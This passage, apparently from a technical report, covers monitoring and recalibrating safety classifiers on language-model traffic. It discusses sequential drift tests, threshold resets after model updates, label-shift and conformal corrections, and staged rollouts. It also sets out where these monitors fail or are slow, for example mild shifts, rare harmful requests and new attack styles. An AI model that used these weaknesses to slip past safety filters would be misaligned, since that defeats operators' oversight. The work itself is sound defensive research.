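A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it on fresh data. If an operator runs it once a day on data that haven't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. A sliding-window test runs after every request. Successive windows share most of their scores, so the results are not independent, but over a long enough period the test will still almost certainly give a false alarm.

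Dividing the 5% by the planned number of tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. But Podkopaev and Ramdas argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that this makes the tests too conservative, because it ignores the overlap between the tests' data. This correction also requires the operator to know in advance when monitoring will end.

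Leong set the KS alarm by simulation instead. He ran the test on 50 streams without shift, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This accounts for the overlap between windows, but only for streams of about the same length. The level is also uncertain, because it depends on the two or three highest values.

### Betting that something has changed

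A betting test is designed for continuous monitoring. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. If they haven't, the game is fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A large fortune is therefore evidence of drift.

Let *s_t* be the score of item *t* and μ₀ the average score before any drift. The gambler's wealth *W* changes according to

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (s_t − μ₀)), with W₀ = 1

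The gambler must choose the bet size, λ_t, before seeing the new score and keep it small enough that a loss can't bring the wealth below zero. A positive λ_t is a bet that scores have risen, and a negative one is a bet that they have fallen. Without drift, the average gain on each bet is zero, which makes the wealth a test martingale.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

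P(W_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler starts with one unit and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. In a fair game, the average final wealth can't be more than one unit, but it would be if more than a share α of gamblers finished with at least 1/α. An operator who sounds the alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, no matter how long the test runs.

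Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built an especially simple test of this kind for robots. At each step, a small neural network sees one old observation and one new one in random order and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time, however cleverly the researchers trained it. After *n* guesses, *S* of them right, the wealth is

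M = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)ⁿ

A right guess multiplies the wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. Thirteen right guesses in a row take it past 100. A network that is right 80% of the time needs about 26 guesses on average to get there. But at 60%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the alarm will probably never sound, even though the data have changed. Smaller bets would detect this weaker drift, but more slowly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a test can guarantee few false alarms but not quick detection.

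Running several of these tests at once can show what has changed. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) monitored both the camera images and the outputs of a simulated aircraft's steering system. They expected a worn sensor to change only the images, and a new airport to change both. Their tests identified sensor wear after 15 observations on average, compared with 38 for an older kind of betting test. The operator of an activation probe could similarly monitor both the request text and the probe's scores. If only the scores change, the cause is more likely to be the language model than the users.

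A gambler who has been losing small bets for months may have almost nothing left when the drift begins. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a classical solution, which gives the gambler a new unit of money with every item:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ_t × r_t)

Here *r_t* is the return on the latest bet. An alarm level of 1/α now guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α items. A level of 100 would be useless for a service with a million requests a day. To guarantee an average of at least 30 days between false alarms, the operator would need a level of 30 million. Because wealth grows by multiplication, one unit growing at a steady rate takes only about 3.7 times as long to reach 30 million as to reach 100.

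Zhou and colleagues' method also lets the gambler keep changing what to bet on as new data suggest what kind of drift is under way. On three real datasets, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this method detected shifts faster than fixed bets did at the same level of false alarms.

All these formulas need the average score from before the drift, which operators can only estimate. In a simulation by Leong with streams of 500 items, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average and up to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores. The problem could be worse over longer streams, because the effect of a small error in the average can build up until it triggers a false alarm.

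### Leong's 800 configurations

Leong tested the KS method on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions made 800 configurations.

The method succeeded in 694 of the 800 cases (86.8%), meaning that it sounded an alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. All 106 failures were due to false alarms, which occurred before the shift began, on the stream without a shift, or both. None was a missed shift. With a window of 100 items, the average delay was 39.7 items.

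The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting a shift to paraphrased requests took 28 items with a small classifier based on the DeBERTa language model and 70 with Llama Guard. Detecting a shift to requests with strings of characters meant to fool a classifier took 37 items with the DeBERTa classifier and 28 with Llama Guard. An operator can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will hold for another.

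Leong stresses that this experiment tested whether a constructed change in scores could be detected, not whether a loss of accuracy could be. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so even a classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would have set off the alarm.

The change was also far more abrupt than would occur in most services, since the stream went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at once. At the average delay of 39.7 items, about 40 of the 100 scores in the window came from the new collection. If the new prompts are only a small part of the traffic, they may never make up that large a share of the window. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the KS method reached a detection rate of 80% only when the new prompts made up 20% of the stream.

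CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate after about 930 items when the new prompts made up only 4% of the stream. That is still 400 times the one-in-10,000 share of harmful requests in the earlier example.

When Leong made the traffic more varied by combining harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS method's false-alarm rate on the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The rate fell to 2.6% when he reset the alarm level using a sample of the mixed traffic. CUSUM sounded an alarm nearly every time in one of two runs, but its false-alarm rate hardly changed in the other.

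The size of the reference sample mattered more than the choice between a KS test and a betting test. When the new prompts rose gradually to 30% of the stream, the KS test detected four of ten shifts with 100 reference scores and all ten with 500. Leong claimed in an earlier version of his paper that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts, but withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from its larger reference sample.

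### Estimating the new false-positive rate

The operator can ask a more useful question after a model update, which is whether the filter still blocks the intended share of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim answer it with a check that needs no new labels. The operator runs the stored calibration prompts through the updated model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

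G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it, and *T* is the frozen threshold. The formula assumes the scores follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, where the update multiplies every score by 1.2 and then adds 0.5, G is about 6.4. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

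Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and model layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the filter failed closed or failed open on separate test prompts. On average, about 103 combinations were damaged.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
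| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The KS test found slightly more of the damage but also raised a needless alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases. That was about 24 needless alarms in that experiment, compared with about five for the estimated rate. The difference would matter more if fewer updates did damage. If one in three did, and the checks performed as they do in the table, about 82% of the estimated-rate alarms would be correct, compared with about 51% of the KS alarms.

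Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula. An operator may prefer the count because it doesn't assume a bell curve. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% threshold, the count depends on only about ten of them, while the formula uses them all.

Because both methods re-score stored harmless prompts, neither can detect new users or new kinds of attack. An operator who has also kept some labelled harmful prompts can run them through the updated model, which would have exposed the loss of detection in the case that failed open.

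### Harmful and harmless drift

All the methods that look for any change in the data will sometimes react to a change that does no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss according to whatever measure of error the operator chooses. Their method needs labels, though these can arrive late or cover only some items. It works as follows:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound *U* on the original risk.
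2. Choose a tolerance ε for how much worse the risk may become.
3. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound *L_t* on the average risk since monitoring began.
4. Sound an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, like the bound in Ville's inequality. The chance of ever raising an alarm over an acceptable change is then at most the limit the operator has chosen, even if the data keep shifting.

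Suppose the operator defines a loss as blocking a harmless request. Let *U* be 1.2% and the tolerance one percentage point, so that the alarm sounds when the lower bound is above 2.2%. If the true rate rises to 3.4% and the lower bound is about three standard errors below the observed rate, roughly 2,000 requests are enough to trigger the alarm. Reviewers need to read only the 70 or so that the filter blocked, because a request that passed can't be a loss. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 35 minutes.

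The same method is almost useless for misses, because reviewers would have to search all the passed requests for the very few harmful ones.

An average over the whole monitoring period can also be slow to reveal a new problem. If the rate is 1% for the first 10,000 requests and 3.4% for the next 10,000, the average rises only to 2.2%. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and sounding an alarm when any of these tests detects a change.

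*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) also tries to distinguish harmful from harmless drift without labels. It uses signals such as a model's confidence to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct, then tests whether average accuracy has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. On a collection of satellite images, the method detected every fall in accuracy of more than three percentage points.

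The estimates must remain calibrated on the new data, but Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without making assumptions about how the data have changed. Sahoo and colleagues showed the danger when they disturbed a toxicity classifier with noise and it made most of its errors with high confidence.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its method can recognise harmful drift, but only under certain assumptions. Any method that works without labels needs some assumption of this kind, because a monitor that has only requests and scores can't detect a change in what counts as a harmful request.

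### What happens before the alarm

A filter goes on making final decisions while its operator is still finding out that something is wrong. The number of extra mistakes is the delay multiplied by the traffic and by the increase in the error rate:

- extra false alarms = days of delay × harmless requests a day × rise in the false-positive rate
- extra misses = days of delay × harmful requests a day × fall in the true-positive rate

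The delay includes the time people take to confirm an alarm and fix the problem. Consider a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and two of the updates that Shire and Kim measured. Mistral's base-to-chat update raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the later update of the chat model lowered the true-positive rate from 73.8% to 36.5%.

| Total delay | Extra harmless requests blocked after the base-to-chat update | Extra harmful requests passed after the chat-model update |
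|---|---:|---:|
| One hour | 5,900 | 1 or 2 |
| One day | 141,000 | 37 |
| One week | 988,000 | 261 |

Many of the blocked users could try again after the repair, but the operator could not take back any dangerous answers to the 261 harmful requests.

At this rate of traffic, the 39.7-item delay that Leong measured would last less than four seconds, so after a shift this obvious, nearly all the damage would come from the time people took to respond. For a service with 100 requests a day, the same delay would last more than nine hours.

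A mild shift can cause more mistakes than a severe one because it takes longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that its method takes longer on average to detect a change when the model's loss has risen less. In many standard tests, halving the increase in the error rate quadruples the data needed to detect it. The filter then makes extra mistakes at half the rate for four times as long, so it makes twice as many before the shift is detected.

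The longest delays come from changes that the monitors can barely detect. Suppose a new kind of attack lowers the true-positive rate in the earlier example from 90% to 45%. The filter then misses another 45 harmful requests a day, and the daily number of blocks falls from 10,089 to 10,044. The operator would have to count blocks for about 44 days before the drop in the total reached three times its chance variation. By then the filter would have let through almost 2,000 additional harmful requests. Even this estimate assumes that the false-positive rate stays exactly the same for six weeks, which is unlikely on any real service.

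When a model update is planned, an operator can avoid the delay by running the stored harmless and harmful prompts through the new version before releasing it. New kinds of attack come without warning, so the operator has to look for them while the filter is already letting some through.

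## Recalibrating the filter and what that cannot repair

An operator who finds a shift can often repair the filter without retraining it. The simplest repair needs only harmless prompts the operator has already stored. Other repairs need a sample of the new traffic, or the true label of each item soon after the filter scores it. None of these repairs changes a decision the filter has already made.

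### A new threshold from stored prompts

After a model update, the operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and apply the quantile rule to the new scores. This requires no labeling and no change to the probe. But the operator must have kept the text of the prompts, because their old scores are useless for the new model.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold this way, using 1,000 prompts, in the nine test cells of their first phase. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target with fresh harmless prompts from the same collection.

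The repair did less for detection. After Mistral's base-to-chat update, the frozen threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts but flagged 15% of harmless ones. The new threshold caught 35.1%, below the 39.6% that the probe caught before the update. On a second collection of prompts, detection was 71.3% before the same update and 62.6% with the new threshold afterwards. In the other seven cells, detection ended up close to or above its old level.

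Detection can fall even after the threshold is re-set, because re-setting uses only harmless scores. In the earlier bell-curve model, harmless items score 0 on average, targets score 3, and the filter catches 75% of targets. If an update lowers only the targets' average, to 2, detection falls to 37% and stays there, because re-setting produces the same threshold as before. If only the harmless scores change, rising by 0.5, re-setting restores the 1% false-positive rate but cuts detection to 57%. The two sets of scores now overlap more, so no threshold can restore both old error rates.

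Resetting the threshold may not be an improvement. After the Mistral update, a reset would spare about 141,000 of every million harmless requests from false alarms but let through another 44 of every 100 harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the old threshold does less harm. An operator who weighs errors this way should reconsider the 1% budget before restoring it.

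The stored prompts must also resemble current harmless traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues' thresholds had the right false-positive rate on Dolly prompts but up to six times that rate on real users' prompts, and recalibrating them on more Dolly prompts would not have helped. Harmful prompts that get into the reference set, accidentally or deliberately, can undo the repair, so the operator should control who can add to it.

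Operators who kept no harmless prompts could use unlabelled live traffic instead. Shire and Kim tested two ways to do this. In the first, operators measure the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold before the update, then choose a new threshold that the same share reaches afterwards. In the second, they keep the old threshold and rescale the probe's inputs so that each has the same average and spread as before the update.

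| Repair | False-positive rate divided by its target |
|---|---:|
| New threshold from stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Matching the old share of live traffic, 1% of it harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, after the harmful share rises to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Rescaling inputs on prompts that are half harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescaling inputs on live traffic, 1% of it harmful | 4.74 to 24.36 |

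Keeping the same share of requests above the threshold works only while the proportion of harmful requests is steady. When that proportion rose from 1% to 5%, harmful requests filled most of the places above the threshold, which raised it and cut detection to between 20% and 32%. When 25% of requests were harmful, detection was below 7%.

Rescaling on live traffic fails in the other direction. Half the prompts used to build the probe were harmful, so its inputs are centred between the harmful and harmless groups. Almost all live traffic is harmless, so centring the inputs on it moves harmless prompts towards the harmful side. In eight of the nine cells, this was worse than no repair.

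### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, a filter with a fixed false-alarm budget needs no repair, because both of its error rates stay the same. A filter that follows the cost rule does need repair, because it compares a cut-off with a probability that depends on the base rate.

The correction is a short piece of arithmetic. Let π₀ be the old base rate, π₁ the new one, and p₀ the probability that the classifier gives an item. The corrected probability p₁ satisfies

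log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − log(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

This is Bayes' theorem again, applied to a change in base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker emphasised in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) that the classifier needs no retraining.

The operator still has to estimate π₁. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to do this from the classifier's decisions on unlabelled data. They imagine a classifier that reads chest X-rays. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the classifier flags about 0.1% of all patients. In January, it flags 5%.

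Suppose tests in August showed that the classifier catches 70% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of other patients. The share *b* that it flags is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so

π = (b − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With *b* at 5%, the new base rate is (0.05 − 0.0003) / (0.7 − 0.0003), or 7.1%. An X-ray that indicated a 2% chance of pneumonia in August has log-odds of −3.89. The correction adds the log-odds of the new base rate, −2.57, and subtracts those of the old one, −6.91. This gives 0.44, or a chance of about 61%. A doctor who used the August probability in January would send home many patients who probably had pneumonia.

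With more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues solve the same equation using a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate from the classifier's probabilities. They correct every probability using a first guess at the base rate, average the corrected probabilities to get the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

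Both methods assume label shift, meaning that the proportions of the classes change but the items within each class look the same as before. A pneumonia outbreak may come close to this, because it adds patients without changing what the disease does to a lung. The assumption fails when attackers find a new wording or a model update changes the scores.

When harmful requests are very rare, the estimate is also extremely sensitive to changes in the false-positive rate. The earlier filter catches 90% of harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate rises to 1.1%, the formula gives a base rate of about one in 820, which is twelve times too high. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.9%, the formula gives a negative base rate.

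A better classifier doesn't fully solve this. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper limit on their method's squared error, which is inversely proportional to the square of a number that can't exceed the share of the rarest class, even for a perfect classifier. If that class makes up one in 10,000 items, this multiplies the limit by at least 100 million. The method therefore suits common categories such as spam or hate speech much better than rare ones such as requests for help with weapons.

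### Reweighting old data to resemble new data

Other repairs assume covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but any given item is as likely to be a target as before. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough to show how this differs from label shift. A cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic than it was in summer, so a method that assumes this probability has not changed will miss cases.

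Much of the work on covariate shift uses conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The operator chooses how often the set should contain the true label, say 90% of the time, and this share is called coverage. The basic method has three steps:

1. For each labelled calibration item, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high result means a bad mistake.
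2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new item, calculate the same quantity for each possible label, and include every label whose result is at or below the cut-off.

If the set contains only "harmless" or only "harmful", the filter can act on it. If it contains both or neither, the filter abstains and a person or another system has to decide.

The promised coverage holds only if new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method by giving each old item a weight:

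w(x) = how common x is in the new data / how common x is in the old data

The cut-off then leaves 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the items, at or below it.

An operator can apply the same weighting to the quantile rule that sets a filter's threshold. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmless calibration prompts are short and 100 are long. The filter flags 0.5% of the short ones and 5.5% of the long ones, for an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the new traffic is long, the rate rises to 3%. Giving each short prompt a weight of 0.56 and each long prompt a weight of 5 makes the calibration sample resemble the new traffic, and this raises the threshold enough to bring the rate back to about 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with a similar pair of groups.

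Weighting makes the sample less informative because a few items now carry much of the total weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the usual rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted prompts are about as informative as 360 prompts drawn from the new traffic.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so coverage with one unlucky sample can be lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives limits on coverage for a single sample, and obtains a firmer guarantee by aiming for more coverage than the operator needs. Tong and colleagues' stricter threshold rule uses the same kind of safety margin.

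All this assumes the weights are known, but in practice the operator has to estimate them. Leong trained a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings and converted its outputs into weights. For three of his four safety classifiers, this simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Its outputs therefore implied that no old prompt could ever occur in the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum Leong had allowed. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, but the method produced no warning. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily have mistaken for a good result.

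Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and Leong had only a few hundred prompts. With so many numbers, a classifier can find accidental differences between almost any two small groups. To check this, he randomly split one set of unshifted prompts into two groups. For one safety classifier, the weighting model separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did barely better than chance on other prompts.

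Leong then compressed each embedding to 32 numbers before estimating the weights. For a shift to known jailbreak prompts, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% with Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% with ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, against a target of 90%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both classifiers did. Leong did not measure the improvement for the third affected classifier or for other kinds of shift.

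These coverage figures are a poor guide to how the method would perform in deployment. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test violated the assumption of covariate shift. A filter can also reach 100% coverage by including both labels every time and never making a decision, and Leong did not measure how often his filters abstained. Neither problem affects his diagnosis of the collapsed weights. An operator could check for the same failure by testing the weighting model on prompts it hasn't seen and counting how many weights are at the minimum.

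### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumptions about how the data change. Their method waits for the true label of each item and then makes the next prediction set slightly larger or smaller:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the operator's target error rate, α_t is the level currently in use, and γ is the step size. The error err_t is 1 if the latest set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. After an error, α_t falls, which widens the next set. After a success, α_t rises a little.

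If applied to a filter's false alarms, the rule would raise the threshold each time the filter blocked a harmless item and lower it slightly each time the filter passed one. With a target of 1%, one false alarm would raise the threshold as much as 99 correct passes would lower it. The controller for collider triggers works similarly, but it counts accepted events and needs no labels.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *n* items, the average error differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{n+1}) / (γn). The level can't wander far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the method makes no errors and above 1 it makes nothing else. Therefore

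|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γn)

This holds however the data change, even if an opponent chooses them. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.005, the average error rate is guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target after about 200,000 labelled items. After 1,000 items, it is guaranteed only to be below about 21%.

Meeting an average target doesn't protect any particular person. A filter that blocked every harmless request on one day in a hundred, and none on the other 99, would meet a 1% target. The rule can also overcorrect. With the same step size, three false alarms in a row take α_t from 0.01 to just below zero. The filter then blocks nothing, not even a dangerous request unrelated to those false alarms, until about 97 more harmless requests have passed.

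A smaller step makes such gaps rarer but slows the response to a real shift. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès's earlier theory suggests a step proportional to how much the correct level varies over time. An operator seldom knows the amount of variation in advance.

The larger obstacle for a safety filter is that blocked items usually return no label. If the operator counts unlabeled items as correctly blocked, the filter appears to make no false alarms, so the threshold keeps falling. In the example, α_t would reach 0.5 after 9,800 requests, and the filter would block half of all harmless traffic. If the operator instead counts every block as a false alarm, the rule holds the total block rate at 1%. If attacks then grew to 5% of traffic, the filter could stop at most a fifth of them.

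The operator can't use late labels from audits and appeals to update the filter either, unless they correct for how those items came to be labelled. The method is better suited to forecasting tomorrow's temperature or electricity demand, where the true value becomes known whatever the forecaster predicted.

### Restoring precision by deciding less

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the downsides of repairs after two controlled shifts. Their filter sorts each question to a virtual assistant by what the user wants, and answers only if its score is high enough. Precision is the share of answered questions that the filter sorted correctly, and the target was 90%. Some questions are out of scope, so any answer to them is wrong.

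The researchers first raised the share of out-of-scope questions from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%. With the old threshold, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions brought precision back to 93.5%, but the filter then answered only 45.5% of questions. With estimated proportions, which are all a real operator would have, the filter answered 68.7% of questions and its precision was 86.7%, still below the target.

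The second shift left the questions unchanged but turned some confident, correct answers into errors, as if the meaning of those questions had changed. Reweighting can't help here because old and new questions look identical. When the change affected 5% of the confident, correct answers, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the filter answered about half the questions. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the filter answered nothing.

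They also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. When the change affected 2.5% of the answers, the monitor detected only 11.3% of such shifts within 2,000 probes. A safety filter could have the same problem when an innocent phrase becomes a code word or the company bans something it used to allow.

Sorting an assistant's questions is a much lower-stakes task than blocking dangerous requests, and abstaining does little harm in that setting. If a safety filter abstains on half its traffic, however, the operator must find reviewers for those requests, block them or let them through. The study still shows that a repaired precision figure means little unless the operator also reports what share of the traffic the filter decides on.

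Some shifts need a new classifier. Anthropic's August update to the Fable 5 biology filter, for instance, involved new rules and retraining, because the old filter didn't separate ordinary biology from dangerous biology well enough. Changing the threshold would only have traded one kind of error for the other.

### Frequent updates or a frozen threshold

An operator could repeat any of these repairs every week. Frequent updates follow real changes sooner, but they create errors that a frozen threshold doesn't have.

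One source of error is chance. Suppose nothing changes, and every week the operator resets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 new harmless prompts. In about one week in eight, the difference between samples will make the actual false-positive rate at least double or fall by at least half from the week before. By Shire and Kim's definition, the operator would have made a working filter fail closed or fail open. With 10,000 prompts a week, a change that large would almost never happen. Reusing the same prompts avoids the problem, since the threshold then stays the same unless the model changes.

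The filter's own decisions can also bias its updates. If an operator keeps only the requests that the filter passed and calibrates on those, the sample lacks the highest-scoring harmless requests. The next threshold is then too low and blocks another 1% of the harmless requests that the previous one would have passed. After ten weekly updates the false-positive rate is 9.6%, and after a year it is about 41%. Users add to this effect if they stop asking questions that the filter tends to block, because those questions disappear from later samples too.

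A slow decline can pass every weekly check. If the operator accepts any update that catches at most two percentage points fewer attacks than the previous version, ten updates can lower detection from 90% to 70%. Similarly, an alarm that goes off when the false-positive rate doubles within a week will miss a rate that grows by a fifth each week, even though that rate is more than six times as high after ten weeks. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, for the same reason that Leong kept his reference scores fixed.

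Changing the threshold weekly also produces 52 different filters a year, so the operator loses the reproducible decisions and tested configuration that a frozen threshold provides.

A reasonable compromise for a safety filter is to measure its error rates on a schedule and after every model update, and to change the threshold only if a rate has moved beyond a limit set in advance. Constant adjustment is easier to justify for a collider trigger, because the collider's beams fade in every run and the controller can measure the acceptance rate within minutes.

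### Changing a threshold in stages

Before introducing a new threshold, the operator can try it without letting it decide anything:

1. Calculate the new threshold, and write down the error rates that it has to achieve.
2. Run it in parallel with the old one on live traffic. Only the old threshold acts, and the system records every item on which the two disagree.
3. Compare the two on those items and on stored examples, counting each kind of attack and each kind of harmless request separately.
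4. Have someone who did not design the change approve or reject it against the written limits.
5. Put the new threshold into service, and keep the previous version ready to run.

The most useful requests to read are those that score between the old and new thresholds. Suppose an update raises all scores by 0.5 in the bell-curve model, and the operator plans to raise the threshold by 0.5. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, about 23,900 harmless requests and 13 harmful ones score between the two thresholds. A reviewer would find about one harmful request in every 1,800 of these, compared with one in 40,000 among all the requests that the new threshold lets through.

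Proving that the new threshold meets its limits may still take many labelled decisions. Priye and colleagues calculate that if 5% of a filter's decisions are wrong, an operator needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80% chance of proving that the error rate is below 10%. To prove it for fifty groups of users or subjects at once, the operator needs 450 from each group, or 13,407 from each if the true error rate is 9%. An operator who wants separate guarantees for many subjects should expect the filter to fail some of these tests even when its error rate is within the limit.

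A parallel run also can't show how people will react to the new threshold, because they encounter only the old one during the trial. Users rephrase requests that the filter blocks, and attackers look for whatever it lets through. The old threshold's mistakes also continue during the trial. If the threshold is changing because of a model update, the operator should do the trial before releasing the new model, on a sample of traffic if running both models on every request costs too much.

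A rollback has to restore the language model, probe and threshold together. Restoring last month's threshold while keeping this month's model would recreate the mismatch the operator was trying to repair.

Reversing a threshold change prevents further errors but does not undo earlier ones. For both safety filters and collider triggers, raising the threshold should therefore get a longer trial than lowering it, because nobody can recall a dangerous answer or recover a discarded collision.
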